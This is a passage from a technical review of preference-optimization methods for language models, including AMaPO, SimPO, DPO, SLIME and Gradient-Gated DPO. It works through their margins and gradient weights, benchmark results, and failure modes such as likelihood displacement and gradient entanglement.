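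Every rule that only adjusts weights or targets still gives the misranked pair more than half of the total. γ-PO and RMiPO have opposite aims but give that pair the same share, because the pair's weight is already close to the maximum. They differ mainly in how they divide the rest between the easy and ambiguous pairs. Taking a badly misranked pair out of training requires removing it or changing its loss, as RMO and MixDPO can do.

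### When pressing hard pairs should help

As a policy improves, wrong labels account for more of its apparent mistakes, so above a certain accuracy, training it harder on misranked pairs stops helping on balance. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong, independently of the policy's mistakes, and the policy ranks a share $a$ of pairs correctly. Its ranking then differs from a wrong label on $a\varepsilon$ of pairs and from a right label on $(1-a)(1-\varepsilon)$. These shares are equal when $a=1-\varepsilon$, meaning the policy is as accurate as the labels. If 15% of labels are wrong, this happens at 85% accuracy.

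In most of the experiments above, sparing hard pairs worked better than pressing them. This conflicts with the argument just given, which implies that pressing should usually work better because most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. Wu, Xie and colleagues also found that sparing worked better when they compared simple filters. Dropping the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients worked better than dropping the 20% with the smallest, or a mix of the two.

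Wrong labels can explain part of this. Wu, Xie and colleagues used human preferences over dialogues, as did Ru and colleagues, and disagreement and mistakes are common in such data. But γ-PO, AlphaDPO and ξ-DPO also improved on SimPO when each pair consisted of the answers a reward model scored best and worst out of five. These labels contain no random errors, though they contain the reward model's biases. Such biases violate the assumption that errors are independent, and can make pressing harmful well before the turning point.

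Another explanation is that many hard pairs have correct labels but would take too many updates to reorder. A pair with a 50-nat deficit can stay in the wrong order after many updates, while the same updates spread over easier pairs might improve the model's writing. Training less on hard pairs could then raise win rates while ranking accuracy stayed the same or fell. The main comparisons for these methods use win rates, so they can't distinguish this explanation from the one based on wrong labels.

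None of these rules deliberately switches at the turning point from pushing hard on misranked pairs to easing off them. MixDPO trains on close pairs last, but by then it has stopped training against the rejected answer, so a wrong label does less damage.

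## AMaPO, a margin aimed at misranked pairs

Deng and colleagues presented AMaPO (Adaptive Margin-attached Preference Optimization) at the AAAI conference in 2026. It trains harder on hard pairs, an approach that is disputed. It adds a target margin only to pairs whose score gap is below the batch average, and the margin grows as the gap falls further below that average. AMaPO uses SimPO's per-token score and needs no reference model, ratings or second network.

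### Four cases

Deng and colleagues motivate AMaPO by asking whether the policy ranks each pair correctly and whether the pair's score gap has reached the target margin.

| Policy's ranking | Score gap | Update | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | at or above the target | mild | ideal |
| Right | below the target | strong | overfitting |
| Wrong | at or above the target | mild | underfitting |
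| Wrong | below the target | strong | ideal |

The gradient weight $\sigma(\gamma-s)$ is 0.5 when the gap $s$ equals the target $\gamma$, so "strong" means a weight above 0.5. A wrongly ranked pair has a negative gap, so it can reach its target only if the target is also negative.

DPO sets negative targets for pessimistic pairs, so these pairs can meet their targets while still ranked in the wrong order. This is the premature satisfaction that Yuan and colleagues describe. Yang and colleagues get the same result by treating DPO as a smooth version of a margin ranking loss whose target is the reference margin.

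The claim that DPO overfits is harder to defend. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the reference model favours the preferred answer by 30 nats, which gives a target of 3. The policy starts exactly at that target and can fall below it only if training reduces the preferred answer's lead. A strong update then restores some of the lost lead. It is fair to object that DPO starts easy pairs with a weight of 0.5, but that counts as a mild update under the four cases.

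The overfitting case fits SimPO better, because SimPO's constant target keeps updates strong on correctly ranked pairs that fall short of it. SimPO avoids the underfitting case because no misranked pair can reach its positive target.

However, a constant target of zero would avoid both faults, because every correctly ranked pair would be above it and every misranked pair below it. By this standard, SimPO without its margin is already ideal, yet Meng and colleagues found that adding the margin raised win rates on both Mistral models. Deng and colleagues say elsewhere that a zero target may underfit, but this doesn't follow from the four cases. The cases show what is wrong with a negative target, but not how large a positive one should be. Nor do they show that strong updates on correctly ranked pairs hurt performance on new data, which is what overfitting usually means.

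### How AMaPO sets the margin

Deng and colleagues define an ideal target, the "oracle ranking margin", as the difference between the two answers' rewards under the best possible reward function. A pair whose score gap is below this value would get it as a margin, and a pair above it would get none. Nobody knows the oracle value, so AMaPO uses the average score gap in the current batch for every pair in that batch, although the oracle value would differ from pair to pair.

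Let $s$ be a pair's score gap, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma_B$ be the mean and standard deviation of the gaps in the batch. The method first computes

$$g=\max\!\left(0,\;\mu\cdot\frac{\mu-s}{\sigma_B}\right)$$

The fraction measures how far the pair falls short of the average, in standard deviations. Multiplying it by $\mu$ makes the margins larger as the policy's average gap grows. The margin is then

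$$\gamma=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } g=0\\ \beta e^{g} & \text{if } g>0\end{cases}$$

and the loss is the usual $-\log\sigma(s-\gamma)$. As in AlphaDPO, a stop-gradient treats $\gamma$ as a fixed number during each update, so the policy can't lower the loss by lowering the target.

Deng and colleagues justify the exponential through perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Perplexity equals $e$ raised to minus the average log-probability per token. Because $s$ is a scaled difference of these averages, $e^{\mu}$ is the typical ratio of the rejected answer's perplexity to the preferred answer's, raised to the power $\beta$. With $\beta=2$ and $\mu=0.5$, a rejected answer typically has about 1.28 times the perplexity of the preferred one. This interpretation adds no information about a pair's quality, because the perplexities come from the same log-probabilities as the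 score gaps.

### A batch of four pairs

In a batch with score gaps of 3, 1, 0 and −2, the mean gap is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.80. The pair at 0 is 0.5/1.80 = 0.28 standard deviations below the mean, so with $\beta=2$, $g=0.14$ and the margin is $2e^{0.14}=2.30$. For the pair at −2, $g=0.69$ and the margin is 4.00.

| Score gap | Margin | Weight without margin | Weight with margin | Share of total without | Share of total with |
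|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3% | 2% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 16% | 12% |
| 0 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 29% | 41% |
| −2 | 4.00 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 52% | 45% |

The misranked pair gets the largest margin, but its weight rises less than the tied pair's because it was already close to 1. Its share of the total gradient weight falls from 52% to 45%. Compared with a loss that has no margin, AMaPO mainly shifts weight towards borderline pairs. It does shift weight away from correctly ranked pairs relative to SimPO's constant target. With a constant target of 1, the top two pairs would have 27% of the total instead of 14%.

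The ceiling also limits the damage from wrong labels on badly misranked pairs. If the label on the pair at −2 is wrong, the margin raises its weight only from 0.88 to 0.998. The margin adds much more weight to a borderline pair with a wrong label.

The margin also jumps at the batch average. A pair whose gap is just above the average gets no margin, while one just below gets a margin of about $\beta$, since $e^{g}$ is close to 1 when $g$ is small. In this batch, a gap of 0.51 would have a weight of 0.38 and a gap of 0.49 a weight of 0.82, even though the policy's preference is almost the same in both cases.

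Because the cutoff is the mean rather than zero, correctly ranked pairs can also receive margins. Suppose the mean and standard deviation are both 2 later in training. A pair with a gap of 1 is in the right order, but its margin is $2e^{1}=5.44$, which raises its weight from 0.27 to 0.99. AMaPO was meant to prevent this kind of overfitting to correctly ranked pairs.

As the policy improves, more of the pairs that receive a margin are already ranked correctly. If the gaps are spread symmetrically, half the pairs fall below the average gap and receive a margin, however accurate the policy is. At 60% accuracy, four-fifths of these pairs are misranked. At 75% accuracy, half are, and at 90%, only a fifth. AMaPO therefore shifts from correcting errors to widening small positive gaps, which SimPO's constant margin already does.

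A negative batch average reverses the rule. The formula multiplies the shortfall by $\mu$, so the product becomes positive for pairs above the average. Changing the sign of every gap in the example gives −3, −1, 0 and 2, with a mean of −0.5. The pair with a gap of 2 now gets a margin of 4.00, which raises its weight from 0.12 to 0.88, while the two misranked pairs get no margin. If the mean is zero, no pair gets a margin.

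Negative averages are most likely early in training, when the policy barely distinguishes preferred from rejected answers. Deng and colleagues choose the mean partly because earlier work found that score gaps in preference-trained models are skewed to the right. That finding gives less support for using the mean when a model has just started preference training.

### Win rates on Llama and Mistral

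Deng and colleagues tested AMaPO on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, in the Base and Instruct settings that Meng and colleagues used. They searched four values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. The search they list for SimPO has three times as many combinations, and the one for AlphaDPO six times as many, so more tuning doesn't explain AMaPO's results.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with raw win rates in brackets.

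| Setting | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2% (15.5%) | 22.0% (20.3%) | 21.7% (20.6%) | 26.4% (21.4%) |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3% (37.9%) | 44.7% (40.5%) | 46.6% (39.6%) | 46.1% (41.3%) |
| Mistral-Base | 15.1% (12.5%) | 21.5% (20.8%) | 17.2% (13.0%) | 24.3% (20.6%) |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% (24.9%) | 32.1% (34.8%) | 34.2% (33.8%) | 34.5% (35.1%) |

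AMaPO's length-controlled win rate was 1.4 to 4.4 points above SimPO's, but its raw win rate differed by only −0.2 to +1.1 points. Its answers were 3% to 11% shorter than SimPO's, and the length correction gives shorter answers a higher score when raw win rates are similar. AMaPO clearly led AlphaDPO on the two Base models and was nearly level with it on the Instruct models.

The DPO and SimPO figures are identical to those in the SimPO paper, so Deng and colleagues probably did not rerun these baselines. Small differences in training set-up or chance could account for part of the gap. The standard deviations are 1.0 to 1.6 points, so the gain on Llama-3-Base is convincing but the one on Llama-3-Instruct is not. MT-Bench again separated the methods poorly, with AMaPO scoring 0.1 to 0.2 points above SimPO in three settings and 0.2 below it on Llama-3-Base, where it gained most on AlpacaEval.

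Deng and colleagues also compare individual answers. Asked for actors who began on Broadway, the SimPO model gave a list of names, while the AMaPO model added roles and dates. They praise the AMaPO answer as more informative and easier to verify, but some of the added detail is false. It has Neil Patrick Harris starting on Broadway in 1990, before the television series *Doogie Howser, M.D.*, although that series began in 1989. It also has Hugh Jackman originating a role in *Oklahoma!* in 1998, although the musical opened in 1943.

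### Ranking on RM-Bench

RM-Bench tests the method's central claim more directly. The table averages the accuracies that Deng and colleagues report over their four settings.

| Split | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Normal | 56.8% | 58.9% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Hard | 15.4% | 21.8% | 22.7% | 22.7% |

On the Normal split, where both answers have the same style, AMaPO beat SimPO in every setting, by 1.1 to 3.8 points. On Hard, where style and correctness conflict, it gained about 2 points on three models and lost 1.9 on Mistral-Instruct. All four methods scored below the 50% expected from guessing on Hard, so they still mostly follow style there. The best dedicated reward model that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested also scored below 50% on Hard, at 46.6%, though it averaged 70.1% overall, compared with 55.5% to 58.6% for AMaPO.

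The accuracies on these splits almost certainly come from per-token averages or from changes relative to a reference model, although Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by total probability. Total log-probability favours short answers, so a policy scored that way should do badly on Easy and well on Hard, but all four methods do the reverse. The choice of score matters most for DPO. In tests by Liu, Yao and colleagues, leaving out the reference model lowered the average accuracy of DPO models by 6 to 14 points, so DPO's deficit here may partly depend on how it was scored.

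Most of AMaPO's improvement over SimPO comes from the safety questions, many of which compare a refusal with a harmful answer. Averaged over the four settings, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on safety and 1.1 on chat, but by only 0.1 on mathematics and 0.2 on code. Both methods were close to chance on the last two. Deng and colleagues call the improvement in mathematics and code significant, but their figures do not support this.

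### New prompts and unfamiliar answers

Another experiment, meant to measure overfitting and underfitting, uses test sets from Hong, Lee and colleagues' *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025), which studied why reward models fail on unfamiliar data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had earlier separated two kinds of unfamiliar data, those with new prompts and those with answers from new sources.

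Hong and colleagues took 51,200 UltraFeedback prompts, each with four answers, and randomly chose two answers per prompt for training. The other two formed the in-distribution set. The remaining sets used 12,800 held-out prompts, answers from four models that had not contributed to UltraFeedback, or both. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the correct order.

The table shows AMaPO's ranking accuracy on each set, with its lead over SimPO in points.

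| Setting | In-distribution | New prompts | New answer sources | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 79.3% (+1.2) | 92.5% (+1.4) | 83.6% (+7.5) | 83.0% (+7.0) |
| Llama-3-Base | 77.3% (−0.8) | 91.4% (+0.3) | 77.9% (−0.7) | 76.9% (+0.6) |
| Mistral-Instruct | 82.9% (+1.5) | 94.9% (−0.3) | 91.7% (+5.4) | 90.9% (+5.3) |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 84.0% (−0.4) | 96.5% (+0.8) | 94.2% (+0.7) | 94.3% (+1.1) |

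Accuracy is higher on new prompts than on familiar ones, probably because the new pairs are easier to rank. The in-distribution set compares two leftover answers, whereas for the other three sets Deng and colleagues paired the highest-scoring of four answers with the lowest-scoring. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the gap between the best and worst of four answers is on average 1.8 times the gap between two random ones. The difference between the first column and the others is therefore weak evidence about overfitting. Hong and colleagues had avoided this problem by scoring the order of all four answers with a rank correlation, Kendall's τ.

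On the best-against-worst sets, accuracy fell when the answers on new prompts also came from new sources. With Mistral-Base, it fell much less for AMaPO than for SimPO (9.5 points against 15.1), but with Llama-3-Base it fell only slightly less (14.5 against 14.8). The sets are too large for sampling error to explain the Mistral gains, although differences between training runs could also contribute.

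A version of Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote one of the four new answers to each prompt, so the new sources were more familiar to the Mistral policies than to the Llama ones. But SimPO had the same advantage, so this doesn't by itself explain AMaPO's lead.

DPO scored below AMaPO on every set, by 16 to 28 points when both prompts and answer sources were new. But SimPO closed most of that gap, so the comparison supports SimPO's score and positive target at least as much as AMaPO's adaptive margin.

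None of the four sets contains the pairs used for training, so they don't directly measure underfitting. Held-out accuracy can improve even if the margin corrects few of the training pairs it was meant to fix. A better test would count how many of the training pairs that the starting model misranked ended in the right order, as Chen and colleagues did for DPO.

### Removing parts of the method

Deng and colleagues tested versions of AMaPO with parts removed on the two Llama models. The table below gives length-controlled win rates, with raw win rates in brackets.

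| Version | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Full AMaPO | 26.4% (21.4%) | 46.1% (41.3%) |
| No normalisation | 24.8% (20.4%) | 44.2% (39.6%) |
| No exponential | 24.0% (17.6%) | 47.1% (42.9%) |
| Neither | 20.7% (16.4%) | 47.2% (42.5%) |
| No zero margin | 22.3% (21.1%) | 48.6% (45.0%) |

On Llama-3-Base, the full method had the highest win rates. Removing both the normalisation and the exponential lowered the win rate by 5.7 points and put the model below SimPO. On Llama-3-Instruct, three of the four reduced versions beat the full method. The best was the version without the zero margin, which also gives a margin to above-average pairs. It beat the full method by 2.5 points in length-controlled win rate and 3.7 points in raw win rate.

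The standard deviations are about 1.5 points, so the 2.5-point lead is not decisive, and leads of about one point could easily be due to chance. But the results give no reason to think that Llama-3-Instruct needs the zero margin, which is how AMaPO is supposed to stop using gradient on pairs the policy has already learned. Deng and colleagues still conclude that every part is necessary, because each reduced version's MT-Bench score fell from 7.2 to 7.0 or lower. This is weak evidence, since DPO, SimPO and the Instruct model without further training all scored between 6.9 and 7.0 on that benchmark.

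On Llama-3-Base, the zero margin mainly affected answer length. Removing it made answers 20% longer but barely changed the raw win rate. Deng and colleagues suggest that preferred answers tend to be longer in the pairs the policy already ranks correctly, so further training on those pairs teaches it to write longer answers. This is plausible and would explain why AMaPO's advantage over SimPO appears mostly after the length correction. On Llama-3-Instruct, removing the zero margin made answers only 3% longer. The model itself had written both answers in each pair there, so there may have been less of a length difference to learn.

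### Mathematics and other tasks

AMaPO scored below SimPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, in all four settings.

| Setting | DPO | SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 1.36% | 2.49% | 1.30% |
| Llama-3-Base | 4.53% | 4.23% | 4.13% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1.89% | 2.19% | 1.97% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 8.23% | 8.16% | 7.82% |

Deng and colleagues call this a huge drop, but only the drop on Mistral-Base is large relative to the score. These models solve so few of the problems that the other differences could easily be chance. Deng and colleagues suggest that recognising a correct answer and producing one are separate skills, and that a positive margin on correctly ranked pairs may help with mathematics. The two skills may well be separate, but these results aren't good evidence for that, because AMaPO barely improved the ranking of mathematical answers either.

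AMaPO did better on nine standard benchmarks, including MATH. Deng and colleagues ranked the seven methods they compared on each benchmark, then averaged each method's ranks. AMaPO had the best average rank in three settings and came second on Mistral-Base to KTO, a method that learns from unpaired answers. It also beat SimPO by 0.8 to 2.9 points on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. Average rank is a poor measure of how much better a method is, because a lead of a tenth of a point counts the same as a lead of several points.

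### Changing β

AMaPO has only one setting to tune besides the learning rate, $\beta$, but $\beta$ affects training in several ways. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) derives the gradient of SimPO with respect to the per-token lead and finds that $\beta$ both multiplies the whole expression and appears inside the logistic function. The same holds for AMaPO, because its margin is fixed during each update.

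In AMaPO, $\beta$ also affects the size of the margin, because it multiplies the exponential and scales the score gaps in the exponent. If the preferred answers lead by 0.25 nats per token on average, a pair one standard deviation below that average gets a margin of 3.3 when $\beta=2$ and 17.5 when $\beta=5$. Raising $\beta$ therefore enlarges the margins as well as strengthening updates and sharpening the logistic curve.

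On Llama-3-Base, ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback and the length-controlled win rate both rose with $\beta$, peaked at around 3 and then fell. The most common likelihood of preferred answers fell as $\beta$ increased. Deng and colleagues attribute the later decline in accuracy and win rate to a likelihood distribution that has become too sharp. The win rate also fell when Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's constant target, but ranking accuracy kept rising in their test. Because $\beta$ has so many roles in AMaPO, Deng and colleagues' experiment can't show how much the margin contributed to the changes in ranking accuracy and win rate.

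### Larger batches for estimating the average

AMaPO also has a setting for the number of pairs used to estimate the average gap, though Deng and colleagues don't count it as a hyperparameter. They varied this number on Llama-3-Base while keeping the number of training updates constant.

| Measure | 16 pairs | 32 pairs (default) | 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RM-Bench Hard | 24.5% | 25.4% | 25.8% |
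| Accuracy on RM-Bench Easy | 88.2% | 87.8% | 87.5% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 27.9% | 26.4% | 22.1% |
| Raw win rate | 23.5% | 21.4% | 20.8% |

Deng and colleagues present this as evidence that the estimate is robust. AMaPO did beat DPO at every size, but its advantage over SimPO disappeared at 64 pairs, where both had a length-controlled win rate of 22.0%. The default may also depend on hardware. Each update split 128 pairs across four processors, giving each processor 32, the same number the default estimate uses. The same recipe could therefore produce different margins on different hardware.

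They explain the results by arguing that a larger batch estimates the oracle margin more precisely, which strengthens the updates on hard pairs. This would improve Hard accuracy but eventually distort the model's probabilities and make its answers worse. The explanation is uncertain, because doubling the batch doesn't obviously make margins larger on average, and about half the pairs still receive a margin.

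A larger batch makes a negative average gap less likely. Suppose the average gap over the whole dataset is a tenth of a standard deviation, as it might be early in training. The batch average would then be negative about 34% of the time with 16 pairs, 29% with 32 and 21% with 64, so small batches would more often give the margin to the better-ranked pairs. The argument for AMaPO predicts that these reversals do harm, but the win rates suggest that they did none and may even have helped.

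The 1.3-point gain on Hard is small enough to be chance, but the 5.8-point fall in the win rate is about four times the standard deviation of a single score. If the estimation batch caused both changes, the setting that ranked difficult pairs best also produced the worst answers of the three.

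## Whether better ranking leads to better answers

Ranking accuracy measures how a policy scores answers it is given, often written by other models, but users see only the answers the policy writes itself. Several earlier results suggest that ranking accuracy and answer quality don't always improve together. Raising SimPO's target margin continued to improve ranking after the win rate had begun to fall. The AMaPO batch size that did best on RM-Bench Hard had the lowest win rate, and the version of DPO-PoP that ranked more accurately wrote answers that were preferred less often.

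### Two experiments on Pythia

Chen and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia 2.8B. In one experiment, they took checkpoints from a single epoch of DPO. In the other, they trained nine models for five epochs with a factor $k$ that scales the reference margin:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-k\,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

They varied $k$ from 0 to 2, where $k=1$ is ordinary DPO. Changing $k$ changes which pairs get the most weight in training. For the earlier pair with a 20-nat deficit and $\beta=0.1$, the initial gradient weight is 0.88 with $k=0$, as under HyPO, and 0.12 with $k=2$. For a pair that the reference model ranks correctly by 20 nats, these two weights are swapped. A small $k$ therefore makes ranking errors easier to correct.

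For each model, they measured ranking accuracy and had a GPT-4 judge rate 500 answers to training prompts. They then compared both measures with how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values. In both experiments, accuracy and win rate rose together while this distance was small. At larger distances, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The two measures also moved together more closely when $k$ was large.

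The test loss was still falling when the win rate began to drop, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting. Test loss is also computed on given answers, and a developer who used it to decide when to stop training would have missed the drop in win rate.

The experiments cover one model and one dataset, and the model's distance from its starting point also grows with training time, so they don't isolate a cause. Chen and colleagues only speculate that pushing the margin too far damages the writing ability a model acquired in pretraining. Studies that examine the two log-probabilities separately give a more specific explanation.

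### One margin, two outcomes

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so very different policies can have the same loss. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers and training could end in either of two ways.

| Answer | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 30% | 60% | 15% |
| Rejected | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Another good answer | 20% | 15% | 20% |
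| Another bad answer | 10% | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a good answer | 50% | 75% | 35% |

In both outcomes, the preferred answer is three times as probable as the rejected one. The pair has moved into the right order, and with $\beta=1$ the DPO loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.22. But a user is much more likely under A, and less likely under B, to get a good answer than before training.

Real answers are long enough that the policy will almost never generate one word for word. An answer with a log-probability of −180 nats, for example, has a probability of about $10^{-78}$. Training on a pair of such answers therefore affects users only by changing the probability of similar text, and the loss doesn't control how those probabilities change.

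The KL penalty in RLHF should discourage outcome B because it covers every possible answer. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the DPO loss doesn't preserve this protection. They restrict the penalty to answers in the dataset, repeat the derivation and get the same loss. Under the restricted objective, the best policy cuts the probability of every answer in the dataset to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its original value, provided that some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. The proof concerns exact optima, so it shows that the DPO loss is compatible with such a policy but doesn't show that training will reach it.

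### Gradient entanglement

Training can lower the probability of the preferred answer because both answers depend on the same parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A small DPO step on one pair changes those log-probabilities by approximately

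$$\text{preferred: }\;C\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\big)\qquad\qquad \text{rejected: }\;C\big(g_w\!\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta$ times the pair's gradient weight.

Suppose the preferred answer's gradient has length 2, the rejected answer's has length 3, and their cosine similarity is 0.8, so their inner product is 4.8. The preferred answer's log-probability then changes by $-0.8C$ and the rejected answer's by $-4.2C$. The margin grows by $3.4C$, although both answers become less likely. With a similarity of 0.5, the preferred answer's log-probability would rise by $C$ and the rejected answer's would fall by $6C$. Both can fall when the rejected answer has the longer gradient, which Yuan, Zeng and colleagues found is often the case. Both can rise when the preferred answer has the longer gradient, which is a risk if the rejected answer is harmful.

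A target margin affects only $C$, so on a single pair it can't stop the preferred answer from losing probability. Over a whole dataset it can still affect whether preferred answers lose probability, because it changes which pairs have the most influence.

To see what makes the gradients similar, they trained GPT-2 small to name the sentiment of a statement. In one dataset, the two answers were "Positive." and "Negative." In others, both answers ended with the same words, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." The preferred answer's log-probability rose only in the one-word case, and it fell further when the shared ending was longer. The shared words follow almost the same text in both answers, so their gradients point in nearly the same direction, and lowering their probability in the rejected answer also lowers it in the preferred one. At the word that differs, the gradients oppose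 each other and training works as intended.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues also compared several methods on a summarisation dataset. The log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers tended to fall under DPO, as did their per-token averages under SimPO. The preferred answer's likelihood kept rising under methods with a term that directly raises it, including SLiC.

### Likelihood displacement

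In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" for cases in which the preferred answers become less likely while the loss falls. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiment, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. The answers were one token long, so they had no shared endings. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

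| Model | Training pair | Preferred token | Rising tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

This happens because a model scores each token by multiplying an internal vector, which represents the text so far, by a fixed-length vector for that token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, and whatever the two token vectors have in common cancels out.

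Suppose, as an invented example, that the first coordinate stands for negation and the second for emphasis, with No at (1, 0), Never at (1, 2) and Yes at (−1, −1). Subtracting Never from No gives (0, −2). A step in that direction leaves the score of No unchanged, lowers the score of Never by 4 and raises the score of Yes by 2. The margin of No over Never grows, but Yes gains the most.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues proved that one-token answers should be safe, but their proof assumes that the internal vector stays fixed and only the output layer is trained. Their experiment also used tokens with opposite meanings, so the difference between them preserved the relevant meaning.

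For longer answers, Razin, Malladi and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, from the model's internal vectors for the two answers. They trained three models on 512-pair groups from UltraFeedback that differed in CHES score. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the losses. Pairs with high CHES scores often had a longer rejected answer.

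In another experiment, two chat models were trained to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of their own answers with refusals labelled as preferred. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so many pairs resembled "No over Never". Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores raised refusal rates, and by more than adding a fine-tuning term to the loss did.

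These cases were chosen to make displacement visible. Razin, Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests displacement is often benign in that setting.

### How far the losses go

More recent work by Pipano and colleagues shows that preferred answers that lose probability under DPO rarely regain it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on preferences over summaries. Of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became less likely again in every later one. The table gives each model's win rate against the starting model. SquaredPO, Pipano and colleagues' own method, divides $\beta$ for each answer by the ratio of its current probability to its original one. If an answer's probability halves, its $\beta$ doubles, which is meant to resist a further fall.

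| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training, but its summaries were barely better than the starting model's at any point. After one epoch, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was no higher than DPO's. The experiments used settings that suit DPO and were not tuned for SquaredPO.

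Similar dynamics occur in models that take images as input. *ACPO* (2026) tracked DPO's implicit rewards in one such model. The preferred answers' reward rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected answers' reward fell to −25. Implicit rewards start at zero, so the preferred answers were still more likely than before training, but almost all of the roughly 27-point margin came from making the rejected answers less likely.

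Displacement should do the most harm on tasks with few acceptable answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics and reasoning, where several earlier studies found that DPO lowered performance. The lost probability could move to other good answers when someone asks for advice, but a calculation has few correct answers for it to move to.

### SLIME

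A direct remedy is to reward the model for keeping the preferred answer likely. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, add up three terms, and need no reference model:

$$-\lambda_w\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;+\;\lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in y_l}\big[\mathrm{softplus}(-\log\pi_\theta(t)-\delta)^{p}\big]\;+\;\lambda_d\,\max(0,\,m_h-\Delta)\;\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta-m_s)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer. The middle term penalises very low probabilities for tokens $t$ of the rejected answer, because that answer may still contain good grammar and partly correct reasoning. Softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, is a smooth version of $\max(0,z)$. With the paper's $\delta=1.25$ and $p=2.5$, the penalty is 0.14 for a token with probability 0.5 and 21 for one with probability 0.01, before multiplying by $\lambda_l=0.1$.

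The last term widens the gap $\Delta$ between the two answers. It weakens around the soft margin $m_s=1$ and switches off at the hard margin $m_h=1.5$. If $\Delta$ is a per-token average, as the paper's gradient analysis treats it, the hard margin is nearly twice the largest target that Meng and colleagues chose for SimPO, so few pairs may reach it.

Afanasyev and Iov fine-tuned three small models on a third of UltraFeedback and used the rest for preference training. The table gives MT-Bench scores, with Arena-Hard scores in brackets.

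| Model | Before | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.56 (7.5) | 4.92 (11.1) | 4.22 (7.6) | 5.49 (9.7) |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.40 (32.1) | 5.30 (39.0) | 5.72 (25.8) | 5.93 (39.8) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.71 (7.6) | 5.15 (11.8) | 5.03 (0.7) | 6.15 (13.1) |

SLIME beat DPO by 0.6 to 1.0 points on MT-Bench. On Arena-Hard, it trailed DPO on Llama and led by less than the margin of error on the other two models. SimPO's collapse to 0.7 on Gemma probably reflects a poor setting, since the experiments used one untuned configuration for all three models.

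Removing the preferred-answer term hurt most, lowering Gemma's scores to 5.21 and 11.1, about the same as DPO's. Removing the hard margin lowered them only to 5.90 and 12.4. So fine-tuning on good answers explains much of the gain, and the models may have needed more of it because they had been fine-tuned on only a third of the data. This would also explain why a similar term helped here but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate when Meng and colleagues added it to SimPO on a finished chat model. Pang and colleagues found that MixDPO did better than two versions of DPO that support the preferred answer's likelihood on every pair.

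### Gradient-Gated DPO

Another approach is to stop pushing down a rejected answer that is already unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected answer's implicit reward by a gate $q$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-q\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),\qquad q=\sigma\big(50(p_l-0.1)\big)$$

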